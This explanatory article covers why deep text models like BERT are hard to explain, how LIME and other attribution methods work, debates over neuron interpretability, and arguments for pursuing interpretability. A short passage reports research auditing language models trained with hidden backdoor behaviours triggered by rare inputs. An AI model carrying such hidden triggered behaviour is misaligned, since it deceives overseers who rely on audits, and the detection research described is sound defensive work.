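# Explaining deep text models: why it is hard, how LIME tries, and why interpretability is pursued

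## What counts as an explanation of a text model's answer?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a model, or to present it, in terms that a human can understand. Many researchers use "explainability" for the same thing. Interest in it grew with deep learning, which trains neural networks that turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Deep networks can classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, filter spam, translate text and answer questions, often very accurately, but they do not show what their answers are based on. Researchers have devised many methods to find this out. The best known is LIME (2016), which approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the region around a single input. Judging such a method requires some idea of what a text model computes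 and what would count as explaining it.

### From a sentence to a probability

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with a widely used network, BERT, and a fragment of a film review, "entirely predictable and lacks energy".

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token's meaning. In BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. Words with related meanings tend to have vectors that are close together, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup".

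These vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, so the final vector for "energy" also reflects the "lacks" in front of it. The same word therefore gets different vectors in different sentences. BERT's vectors for "die", for example, form separate clusters for the English verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article.

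The last step uses one vector to represent the whole text. BERT's software puts a special marker before the first word, and the marker's final vector serves as this summary. A small component called the classifier head multiplies the vector's 768 numbers by a table of weights to get a score for each label (positive, negative, neutral), then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training sets these weights, along with the rest of the network's roughly 100 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the error on example texts.

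A generative language model, the kind behind chat assistants, has a similar interior but outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picked "all", then "the" now has probability 0.77. A paragraph of output takes hundreds of runs.

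This makes it less clear what an explanation should explain. Asking why a classifier answered "negative" is a question about one number, whereas a generated paragraph is a series of words, each chosen partly by chance and dependent on the words before it. The two kinds of model are still similar, because predicting the next word is itself classification, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, with every word as a possible label. A generative model can also provide a sentiment label if we add "The sentiment of this sentence is" to the review and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

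### A model that people can follow

The usual contrast to deep text models is the much older bag-of-words linear classifier, which ignores word order and keeps only a count of each word. Training gives every word in the vocabulary one weight, above zero if the word is evidence for a positive review and below zero if it is evidence against. To classify a text, the classifier multiplies each word's weight by its count, adds up the results and adds a constant. The resulting score z can be any number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

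Suppose the review is just "predictable, lacks energy", and training has produced the (invented) weights below.

| Word | Weight | Count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| predictable | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| lacks | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| energy | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| constant | | | +0.1 |
| **Score z** | | | **−1.5** |

A score of −1.5 gives a probability of 0.18 that the review is positive. Deleting "lacks" raises the score to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35. A reader can check this with a calculator and predict the effect of any other deletion. The right-hand column is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. This one describes the classifier accurately, including its mistake of counting "energy" in the film's favour when the reviewer complains that there is none.

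Real classifiers have flaws like this too. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) shows some of the largest weights in a linear model of film reviews. The words with large positive weights include "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg", which aren't praise. The weight on "spielberg" raises the score of any review that mentions him.

### Kinds of explanation

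An inherently interpretable model is one whose own computation people can follow. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the standard examples in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which are decision trees of modest size and sparse linear models, those with only a few non-zero weights. A network like BERT needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that such an explanation may not follow the true rationale of the prediction.

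In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, which assigns numbers to how strongly one token draws on another. For a while, researchers took those numbers as a built-in explanation of the network's answers, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

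Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as why a bank's system rejected a particular loan application. A global explanation describes patterns in a model's overall behaviour, which Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest matters more to someone doing science or looking for bias. The table above is a local explanation, while the discovery about "spielberg" is global. With a linear model, getting both kinds takes little extra work because the same weights apply to every text.

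Mucsányi and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in explaining deep networks. The complete network is a perfectly accurate account of itself, but no one can understand it. A single linear model that imitates the network on all possible inputs would be easy to understand but could not be accurate. A compromise is a simple model that imitates the network only near one input. This is called a local surrogate, and it is what LIME builds.

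Whether a surrogate or any other explanation is good depends on what one wants from it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relies on, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers conflated the two, though an explanation can easily have one without the other. They mention systems in which a second model learns from human-written explanations to generate text justifying the first model's decisions. This training rewards text for resembling what a person would write, but does not require it to reflect the first model's computation.

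*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) gives an example of how the gap can arise. The MiCE method looks for small edits to a text that change a model's answer. When applied to a classifier of film reviews from IMDB, it repeatedly changed scores such as "4/10" that reviewers had included in their text. Four of the five tokens that it removed most disproportionately when turning positive answers negative were high ratings. The classifier called one edited review negative even though the review was still overwhelmingly positive. It seems that when a review contained a rating, the classifier could ignore the rest of the text.

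A review might call a film "amazing" and "entertaining" and end with "9/10", and an explanation might highlight the two adjectives. Most readers would accept that explanation at once, because they would have judged the review by the same words. If the classifier used only the "9/10", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which is a practical risk. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) used the same shortcut to test explanation methods. It checked whether a rating appeared among each method's five highest-ranked tokens, and some methods ranked ratings that highly more often than others. The "spielberg" weight is the reverse case, a faithful explanation that looks absurd. Someone who picks explanations by how sensible they seem would wrongly keep the adjectives and wrongly reject "spielberg".

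How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on its use. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, presumably worse than no explanation, because it gives the judge a reason to stop questioning the prediction.

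In principle, plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because no one can directly observe a network's "reasons" and compare them with the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary by task and model. Part of the problem may be the concept itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the word names a relation between model and explanation that researchers have only partly specified. The short definition above is enough to separate the adjectives from the "9/10", but it will not settle every comparison between two methods.

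### Is the linear model really the clear case?

So far the linear classifier has served as the model that needs no explaining. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputed this. Papers of the time, Lipton complained, declared models interpretable without saying what they meant, and the word turned out to cover several properties that need not go together:

- *Simulatability*: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. (Later experimenters use the same word for something they measure, namely how well people predict a model's outputs.)
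- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. For linear models one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. For deep networks there is no comparable guarantee.
- *Post-hoc interpretability*: someone can extract useful information from the trained model afterwards, for instance a verbal justification, a picture or a list of similar cases, without necessarily learning how it works.

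Lipton notes that humans are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, and their explanations have not always been reliable. Admissions officers have justified decisions by citing an applicant's "leadership" or "originality", explanations that often hid discrimination.

Linear models keep their algorithmic transparency at any size, but they can lose simulatability as they grow, because nobody can hold thousands of weights in mind. Lipton concludes that a large enough linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models also lose decomposability when their inputs are engineered features rather than plain words, and they often need such features to compete with deep models.

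A teaching example from Jurafsky and Martin shows the problem with constructed inputs. Their linear classifier has six features, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words and the logarithm of the review's length. For a mixed review of 66 tokens, with made-up weights, the score is 0.833 and the probability of "positive" is 0.70. The length feature contributes 2.93 to the score, which would be −2.1 without it. With the other five features unchanged, a review of twenty tokens or fewer would be classified as negative. Every step is visible and can be redone by hand, but it is still hard to say what a review's length has to do with whether its writer liked the film.

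Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead, because it depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. In text, the weight of "masterpiece" also depends on which other words of praise tend to occur with it and have their own weights.

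The objection from size is weaker for local explanations than for global ones. Lipton says that simulatability might refer to the size of the whole model or only to the computation behind one prediction, and notes that in a decision tree this computation can stay small as the model grows. Similarly, a bag-of-words model with a 30,000-word vocabulary has 30,000 weights, too many for anyone to survey, but it uses only five of them for the review "entirely predictable and lacks energy". BERT uses most of its 100 million parameters to process the same five words, and after the first layer every number it computes depends on more than one word.

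## Why are deep text models hard to explain?

Anyone who has a deep model's parameters can inspect every calculation it makes. But researchers don't know why those calculations result in the behaviour they see, as the AI company Anthropic noted in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023). Some of the difficulty comes from the design of the networks, but much of it comes from language.

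### Vectors without names

In the bag-of-words classifier, every weight belongs to a particular word. The numbers inside a deep model have no such labels. Each token starts as an embedding, and every layer adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write a token's vector after layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is what attention brings in from other tokens, and m(i) is the output of a second component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, has 32 layers, so a token's final vector is the sum of 65 vectors.

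A single number in such a vector, say the 417th, need not stand for anything. In principle, one could rotate all the vectors, adjust the weights that read and write them to match, and get a model with the same outputs but a completely different 417th number. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) attributes this to the network applying no separate non-linear operation to each coordinate. However, the same study found similar patterns along single coordinates in independently trained models, possibly because a few units in the MLP supply most of what a coordinate receives. The coordinates are therefore not entirely arbitrary, but they still have no labels for what they represent.

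Deep text models are also hard to explain because a word's vector depends on the words around it. A word like "energy" therefore has no fixed contribution to the prediction, and an explanation of one review may not apply to the next.

### Words that change each other's effect

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" are each negative on their own, but together they express praise. Hiding "never" from the model changes the score from positive to negative.

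Suppose that a model gives these (invented) scores when it sees the sentence with and without the two words.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| only "never" | −1 |
| only "fails" | −2 |
| both | +3 |

If the two effects simply added up, the full sentence would score −3. It scores +3, and the difference of 6 is an interaction, an effect of several words together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Removing "never" lowers the score by 5 if "fails" is present and raises it by 1 if "fails" is absent, so no single number describes its contribution. A bag-of-words linear classifier has no interactions, because deleting a given word always changes the score by the same amount. LIME also gives each word one number, and Kang and colleagues point out that methods of this kind assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails".

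To be certain of finding every interaction, one would have to run the model on every subset of the words. Each word is either in or out, so n words have 2^n subsets. The six words about acting have 64 subsets, twenty words have about a million, and a hundred have about 10^30. At a billion runs per second, a hundred-word review would take about 40 trillion years. Testing only pairs is feasible, since a hundred words form 4,950 pairs. But "not", "without" and "charm" may need to be considered together, and a hundred words form 161,700 groups of three.

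Most of these combinations don't matter. Kang and colleagues report that a small number of interactions often drives a language model's output, and that most of them involve fewer than five words. Explaining the output is still hard because nobody knows beforehand which interactions are important. SPEX uses their small number and size to search for them without trying every combination.

### Text that makes its point twice

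A classifier might label a film review positive if it contains either "wonderful" or "9/10". When a review contains both, deleting just one doesn't change the label, because the other is still there. Someone who tests words one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although deleting both would reverse the label.

A milder form of this appears even in a linear classifier if one looks at probabilities. Suppose a word has a weight of 2. Deleting it from a review with a score of 6 lowers the probability of "positive" only from 0.998 to 0.982, because the probability levels off near 1. Deleting it from a review with a score of 1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. With a linear model, one can avoid the problem by looking at the score, which falls by 2 in both cases. In a deep network, the same levelling-off can occur in any layer, and looking at the final score does not undo it.

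Removing all the obvious cues together may not explain a prediction either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, report that large language models may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed from the input. They take this as a sign that a model can ignore the text and rely on its internal knowledge, but weaker cues in the remaining words could also be responsible. In the linear model of film reviews, for example, "spielberg" had one of the largest weights, although it is not an obvious sentiment word.

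### What would it mean for a word to be absent?

All of these tests remove words from a text. In the bag-of-words classifier, removing a word sets its count to zero and drops its term from the sum. Removal has no such exact meaning for a model that processes sentences. Deleting "never" from the sentence about acting leaves "Her acting fails to impress", which is ordinary English, but deleting "fails" leaves "Her acting never to impress", which hardly anyone would write. The model's score for that fragment reflects both the missing word and the model's response to broken grammar.

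One could instead hide the word behind a neutral placeholder, as Kang and colleagues do, or replace it with another word, but then the result depends on the replacement. If "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes "Her acting never ceases to impress", it is still praise, which suggests that "fails" makes no difference to the model's answer. If it becomes "Her acting never manages to impress", the meaning is reversed, which suggests that "fails" decides the answer. So there are several reasonable ways to ask what would happen if a word were absent, and they can have different answers.

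Language models also react to changes that people would ignore. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that altered text may make a model refuse to answer, especially if the text has become unnatural. Researchers can learn little from a refusal about how the deleted word affected the original output. They face the same problem when they switch off part of a network instead of deleting part of a text. Setting a unit to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. This is a reason to set the unit to its average value instead, as Arora and colleagues do in their main experiments.

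### Reasons that lie in training

A language model asked who wrote the fourth Gospel will probably answer "John", a word that does not occur in the question. A feature attribution might correctly show that "fourth" and "Gospel" mattered most, but it cannot show why those words lead to "John", because the model learned that connection from its training texts. Similarly, highlighting "Spielberg" in a film review shows that the name raised the score, but not why it did. Presumably, favourable reviews in the training data mentioned the director more often.

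The input may even be nearly irrelevant to the model's output. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe models that answer questions without the information needed to determine the right answer. An attribution method will still divide credit for the answer among the words of the question, because it can't assign credit to anything else.

### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

These obstacles would matter less if people could understand the network by inspecting its parts, and the natural parts to try are its neurons. In a language model, a neuron is one unit of an MLP. It takes a token's vector as input, computes a single number called its activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the token's running sum. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 neurons.

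For several years, many researchers thought that interpreting individual neurons was hopeless. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, in combinations that rarely interfere. If so, knowing one of a neuron's concepts tells you almost nothing about the others, and researchers must first train a second network to separate them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives this account.

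In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the older view that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata had helped to establish that view, and figures from 2023 had seemed to support it. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

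The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations, its two "poles", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. The final collection looks odd on its own, but each step followed from the one before. Poor tools also made some neurons look more mixed than they were. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated uses because the tool covered only the preceding text. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

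Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on decisions such as whether to count "the Titanic" plus "boat comes next" as one job or two, and on how weak an activation to include. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that several kinds of interpretability method can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have not learned anything. A readable label is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron does until it has passed a test it could have failed.

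Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used only the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, but some did mix several.

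Anthropic's own researchers also returned to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a recent technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts a model is poised to put into words. Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

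One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, so its effect is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles rather than cases, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both are evidence against the idea that neurons combine concepts arbitrarily.

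Examining neurons may also help explain an answer when the reason for it lies in training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied models whose extra training had given them hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, which change what a model does when a trigger appears. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before the extra training, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. An attribution over the input could reveal a trigger only if the prompt happened to contain it.

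### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

If every neuron had an accurate label, deep models would be largely decomposable in Lipton's terms, since each part would have a meaning. They still would not be simulatable, because they have too many parts for a person to work through.

Researchers disagree about how many neurons contribute to a prediction. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can use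 a list of 286,000 labelled contributions as an explanation, even if each label is correct.

Some behaviours depend on few neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". To see how common this is, Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for small groups of neurons that the same model repeatedly uses together (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). They counted a group of up to 128 neurons as an explanation if removing it disrupted the prediction and keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction nearly unchanged. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group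 that explained twelve or more layers.

Shilov and colleagues caution that 10.3% is not an upper limit, because their method can miss groups and only examines the last token of a prompt. But the behaviours it found were mostly narrow, such as completing fixed phrases or making a particular word less likely. Retrieval and computation made up 2.9% of the covered prompts they classified. Judging whether a mixed review is favourable probably involves much more than choosing a noun after "an".

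Redundancy exists inside networks as well as in texts. For example, after "an", six neurons in six layers make words beginning with a vowel more likely. Shilov and colleagues switched off all the other neurons in those layers except four that are almost always active, then removed the six in every combination. They measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Removing all six gave a divergence of 4.56, while removing any one gave 0.06 or 0.07, about the same as removing none. An investigator who switched off one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

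A description that fits a neuron's activity on a large collection of ordinary text may not cover unfamiliar inputs. This matters because researchers wanted to read networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had yet tried, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications.

### Can a simpler model stand in for a deep one?

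*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) gives evidence against using a linear classifier's weights to explain BERT instead of examining the network's insides, even when the two models give nearly the same answers. The paper compares the words that four kinds of classifier relied on after training on the same texts. The traditional ones were a linear SVM, which is a linear classifier of the sort described earlier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The deep networks were BERT and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time.

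For each review, they listed each model's ten most important words by its built-in measure, which is the size of the weights for the SVM and attention for the deep networks. To compare two lists, they divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. The table gives the results for Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

| Model | Accuracy | Overlap with the SVM's words |
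|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92.3% | |
| XGBoost | 88.8% | 0.38 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9% | 0.26 |
| BERT | 95.5% | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.38 means the lists shared five or six words out of ten, and 0.18 means about three. For one review of a burrito restaurant, the SVM's list included "sauce", "seating" and "park", while BERT's included "ingredients", "relatively" and a full stop. The only word on both lists was "quick". The overlap between the deep networks' lists was also low, at 0.21.

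Part of this gap may come from using attention, whose value as an explanation is doubtful. But when Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison with two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, the SVM and XGBoost still agreed more with each other than with the deep models. LIME did make the lists of different models more alike. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because LIME uses only a model's predictions, not its internal workings.

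Two models do not always rely on more of the same words when they give the same answer. They did for single sentences from film reviews, but when the task was to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, the words the SVM and the LSTM relied on overlapped less when the models agreed than when they disagreed.

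## Why want an explanation if the model is accurate?

BERT and the linear SVM both classified Yelp reviews accurately, though they relied on mostly different words. Someone who only wants the reviews sorted can choose BERT, which made fewer mistakes, without worrying about which words it used. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that this is sometimes reasonable. They argue that people need explanations when they want something from a system that its accuracy doesn't measure and that they can't fully specify.

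### The argument from incompleteness

In outline, the argument has five steps.

1. People often want more from a system than correct outputs. They also want it to be safe, fair, respectful of privacy and so on.
2. Accuracy is easy to express as a number, but these other aims often are not. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminate.
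3. Engineers can't train a system to meet an aim they haven't specified, and they can't measure whether it does so.
4. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can judge whether that reasoning is sound, even in respects that nobody wrote down beforehand.
5. Explanations are therefore one way to make the gaps in a specification visible.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call such a gap incompleteness. Their conclusion is modest because someone who sees a gap still has to close it, and there may be other ways to find it.

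For example, the classifier that read ratings in IMDB reviews was presumably meant to judge a review by what the reviewer wrote about the film, but its developers trained it to match the labels. A rating such as "4/10" almost always agrees with the label, so a classifier that looks for ratings scores very well, and further training would not discourage this. An explanation that highlights "4/10" shows the developers that their training objective left out how the classifier should judge a review.

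Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention an estimate of a missile's location that combines several measurements. The estimate may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain and allow for it. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, its accuracy on reviews of that kind is likewise 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Testing it on 100,000 reviews would reduce the margin to about a tenth of that. But if its users then apply it to letters without ratings, a margin calculated from reviews with ratings doesn't measure how accurate it will be. The error is a bias of unknown size, and testing on more such reviews won't reveal it.

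The paper describes five situations in which incompleteness arises.

| Situation | What people cannot fully specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | What counts as knowledge | Astronomers want to learn which features govern the formation of galaxies |
| Safety | Every situation in which the system might fail | A car meets a combination of road conditions that nobody thought to test |
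| Ethics | What fairness requires and which biases to look for | Developers discover only afterwards that word embeddings have absorbed gender bias from the training text |
| Mismatched objectives | The real goal, for which the system pursues a substitute | A clinical system aims at lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment |
| Competing objectives | How much of one aim to give up for another | Protecting people's privacy makes a system's predictions worse |

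The argument fits some of these cases better than others. A doctor who sees that a recommendation rests entirely on the expected fall in cholesterol may well notice that the system has ignored the patient's habits. The astronomers want the explanation itself, and checking the model is secondary. When privacy competes with accuracy, the people in charge mainly need to know how much accuracy they would lose at each level of privacy. Explanations of individual predictions might not help them much.

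Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system doesn't need to explain its decisions if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested it so well in real use that they trust the system's decisions, even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are ad servers, sorting post by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance must qualify because it is well tested, since a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Ad servers presumably qualify because their mistakes have little effect, although this is doubtful for job or housing adverts, which a system might show to some groups and not to others.

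The exemption for well-tested systems also weakens the third step. Nobody can list every situation in which two aircraft might meet, yet long experience with collision avoidance systems has made people confident enough to do without explanations. Testing can therefore partly make up for an incomplete specification, though how much depends on the task. Collision avoidance is one narrow job in conditions that change slowly, whereas people ask language models questions that nobody has asked before, and developers may replace a model within months.

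### Faithful explanations and people who notice

An explanation won't necessarily reveal what an incomplete specification of safety or fairness leaves out. A plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that highlights "amazing" when the classifier used "9/10", hides the gap. Incompleteness also makes such errors harder to catch, because when people most need an explanation, they have few other ways to check the model and few ways to check the explanation.

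The argument also relies on people recognising faults they could not have described in advance, which is often plausible. Hardly anyone would think to specify that a sentiment classifier must not reward directors' names, but the large weight on "spielberg" looks wrong as soon as people see it. Other faults look sensible. If an explanation shows that a lending model relies on an applicant's postcode, a reader may think of house prices and approve, although the postcode may be standing in for ethnicity. User studies would need to measure how often people notice faults in practice.

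Safety poses a further problem, because nobody can examine every input. Engineers who can't test a car in every situation can't read an explanation of what it would do in every situation either. A local explanation can reveal a fault only if the fault affects an input that someone examines. Ratings are common in IMDB reviews, so a few dozen explanations would probably expose that shortcut, but they would almost certainly miss a hidden trigger that appears in one text in a million. Finding rare failures requires a global explanation, which is much harder to obtain from a deep network.

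Doshi-Velez and Kim don't assume that these conditions hold. They complain that researchers have judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they spend most of their paper proposing better evidence, from experiments with experts on real tasks to automatic measures that involve no people. The argument shows where a good explanation would be valuable, but researchers have to establish separately whether a particular method provides one.

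### Could people pursue the real aims directly?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes that opacity is the problem. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. On this view, interpretability is one possible solution, and treating it as the goal makes people overlook others.

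A bank that wants to avoid discriminating between men and women can compare approval and error rates for the two groups. It can also submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. Neither check requires understanding the model, and both produce a number the bank can track over time. By contrast, an explanation may not mention sex even though the model infers it from something else.

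Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept much of this. They note that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions. Their argument concerns aims and faults that nobody has defined yet. A bank can compare only the groups it has thought of and has data on. The gender bias in word embeddings was a pattern in the data that people noticed too late to have designed a test for it.

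Explanations and direct tests may therefore be useful at different times. If an explanation suggests that a classifier relies on ratings, developers can remove the ratings from a set of test reviews and measure how far accuracy falls, which is the kind of direct test Krishnan recommends. They then no longer need the explanation to monitor this fault. So the objection succeeds wherever people can say what they want, which limits the incompleteness argument to faults they haven't thought of, and even there it holds only if explanations help to find them.

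Krishnan also points out that causes are not justifications. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons fired. The description could be correct without showing whether the answer was a good one. This is a serious problem for someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know if the refusal was right. It is less of a problem for a developer looking for faults, who wants to know the cause whether or not it justifies the answer. "Spielberg", for example, is informative to a developer because it is a cause of the classifier's answer and a bad reason for it.

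In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between the two for medicine. Opacity matters there to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it was developed on, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Post-hoc explanation is the most common response, but Grote also considers relying on a model's proven reliability and designing models to be interpretable from the start, which Rudin advocates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

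### Explanations that no result could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and appealing pictures to support their explanations, and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. A striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network even when it misrepresents the network.

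They use the normal distribution to show how intuition can fail. In many dimensions, most points drawn from it lie in a thin shell some distance from the centre, like the skin of a soap bubble. With 768 dimensions, the length of BERT's vectors, and a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly all points are between 26 and 30 units from the centre. People may instead expect a dense cloud around the centre with a few outliers, because the one-dimensional bell curve is highest there.

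Their main case study is saliency methods, which show feature attributions by highlighting the input. In one experiment they review, researchers replaced a trained image network's parameters with random ones, and many of the methods produced nearly the same pictures as before. The pictures looked convincing because they often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and people also pay attention to edges. Such an explanation could never reveal a fault in a model, because it hardly depends on the model.

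It is also easy to make an unfalsifiable claim about text. Suppose an explanation highlights "amazing", but deleting the word leaves the prediction unchanged. A defender can reply that "amazing" did matter and that the model relied on "entertaining" once it was gone. Because texts are redundant, this may be true. To make the claim testable, the defender has to predict the effect of deletions in advance, for example that deleting both adjectives will lower the probability of "positive" by at least 0.2, while deleting the rating will make little difference.

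This is an objection to much research practice, though Leavitt and Morcos explicitly say that intuition is a fine place to start, as long as researchers turn it into predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. That definition can exclude explanations that make no predictions, but an explanation that satisfies it may still predict wrongly.

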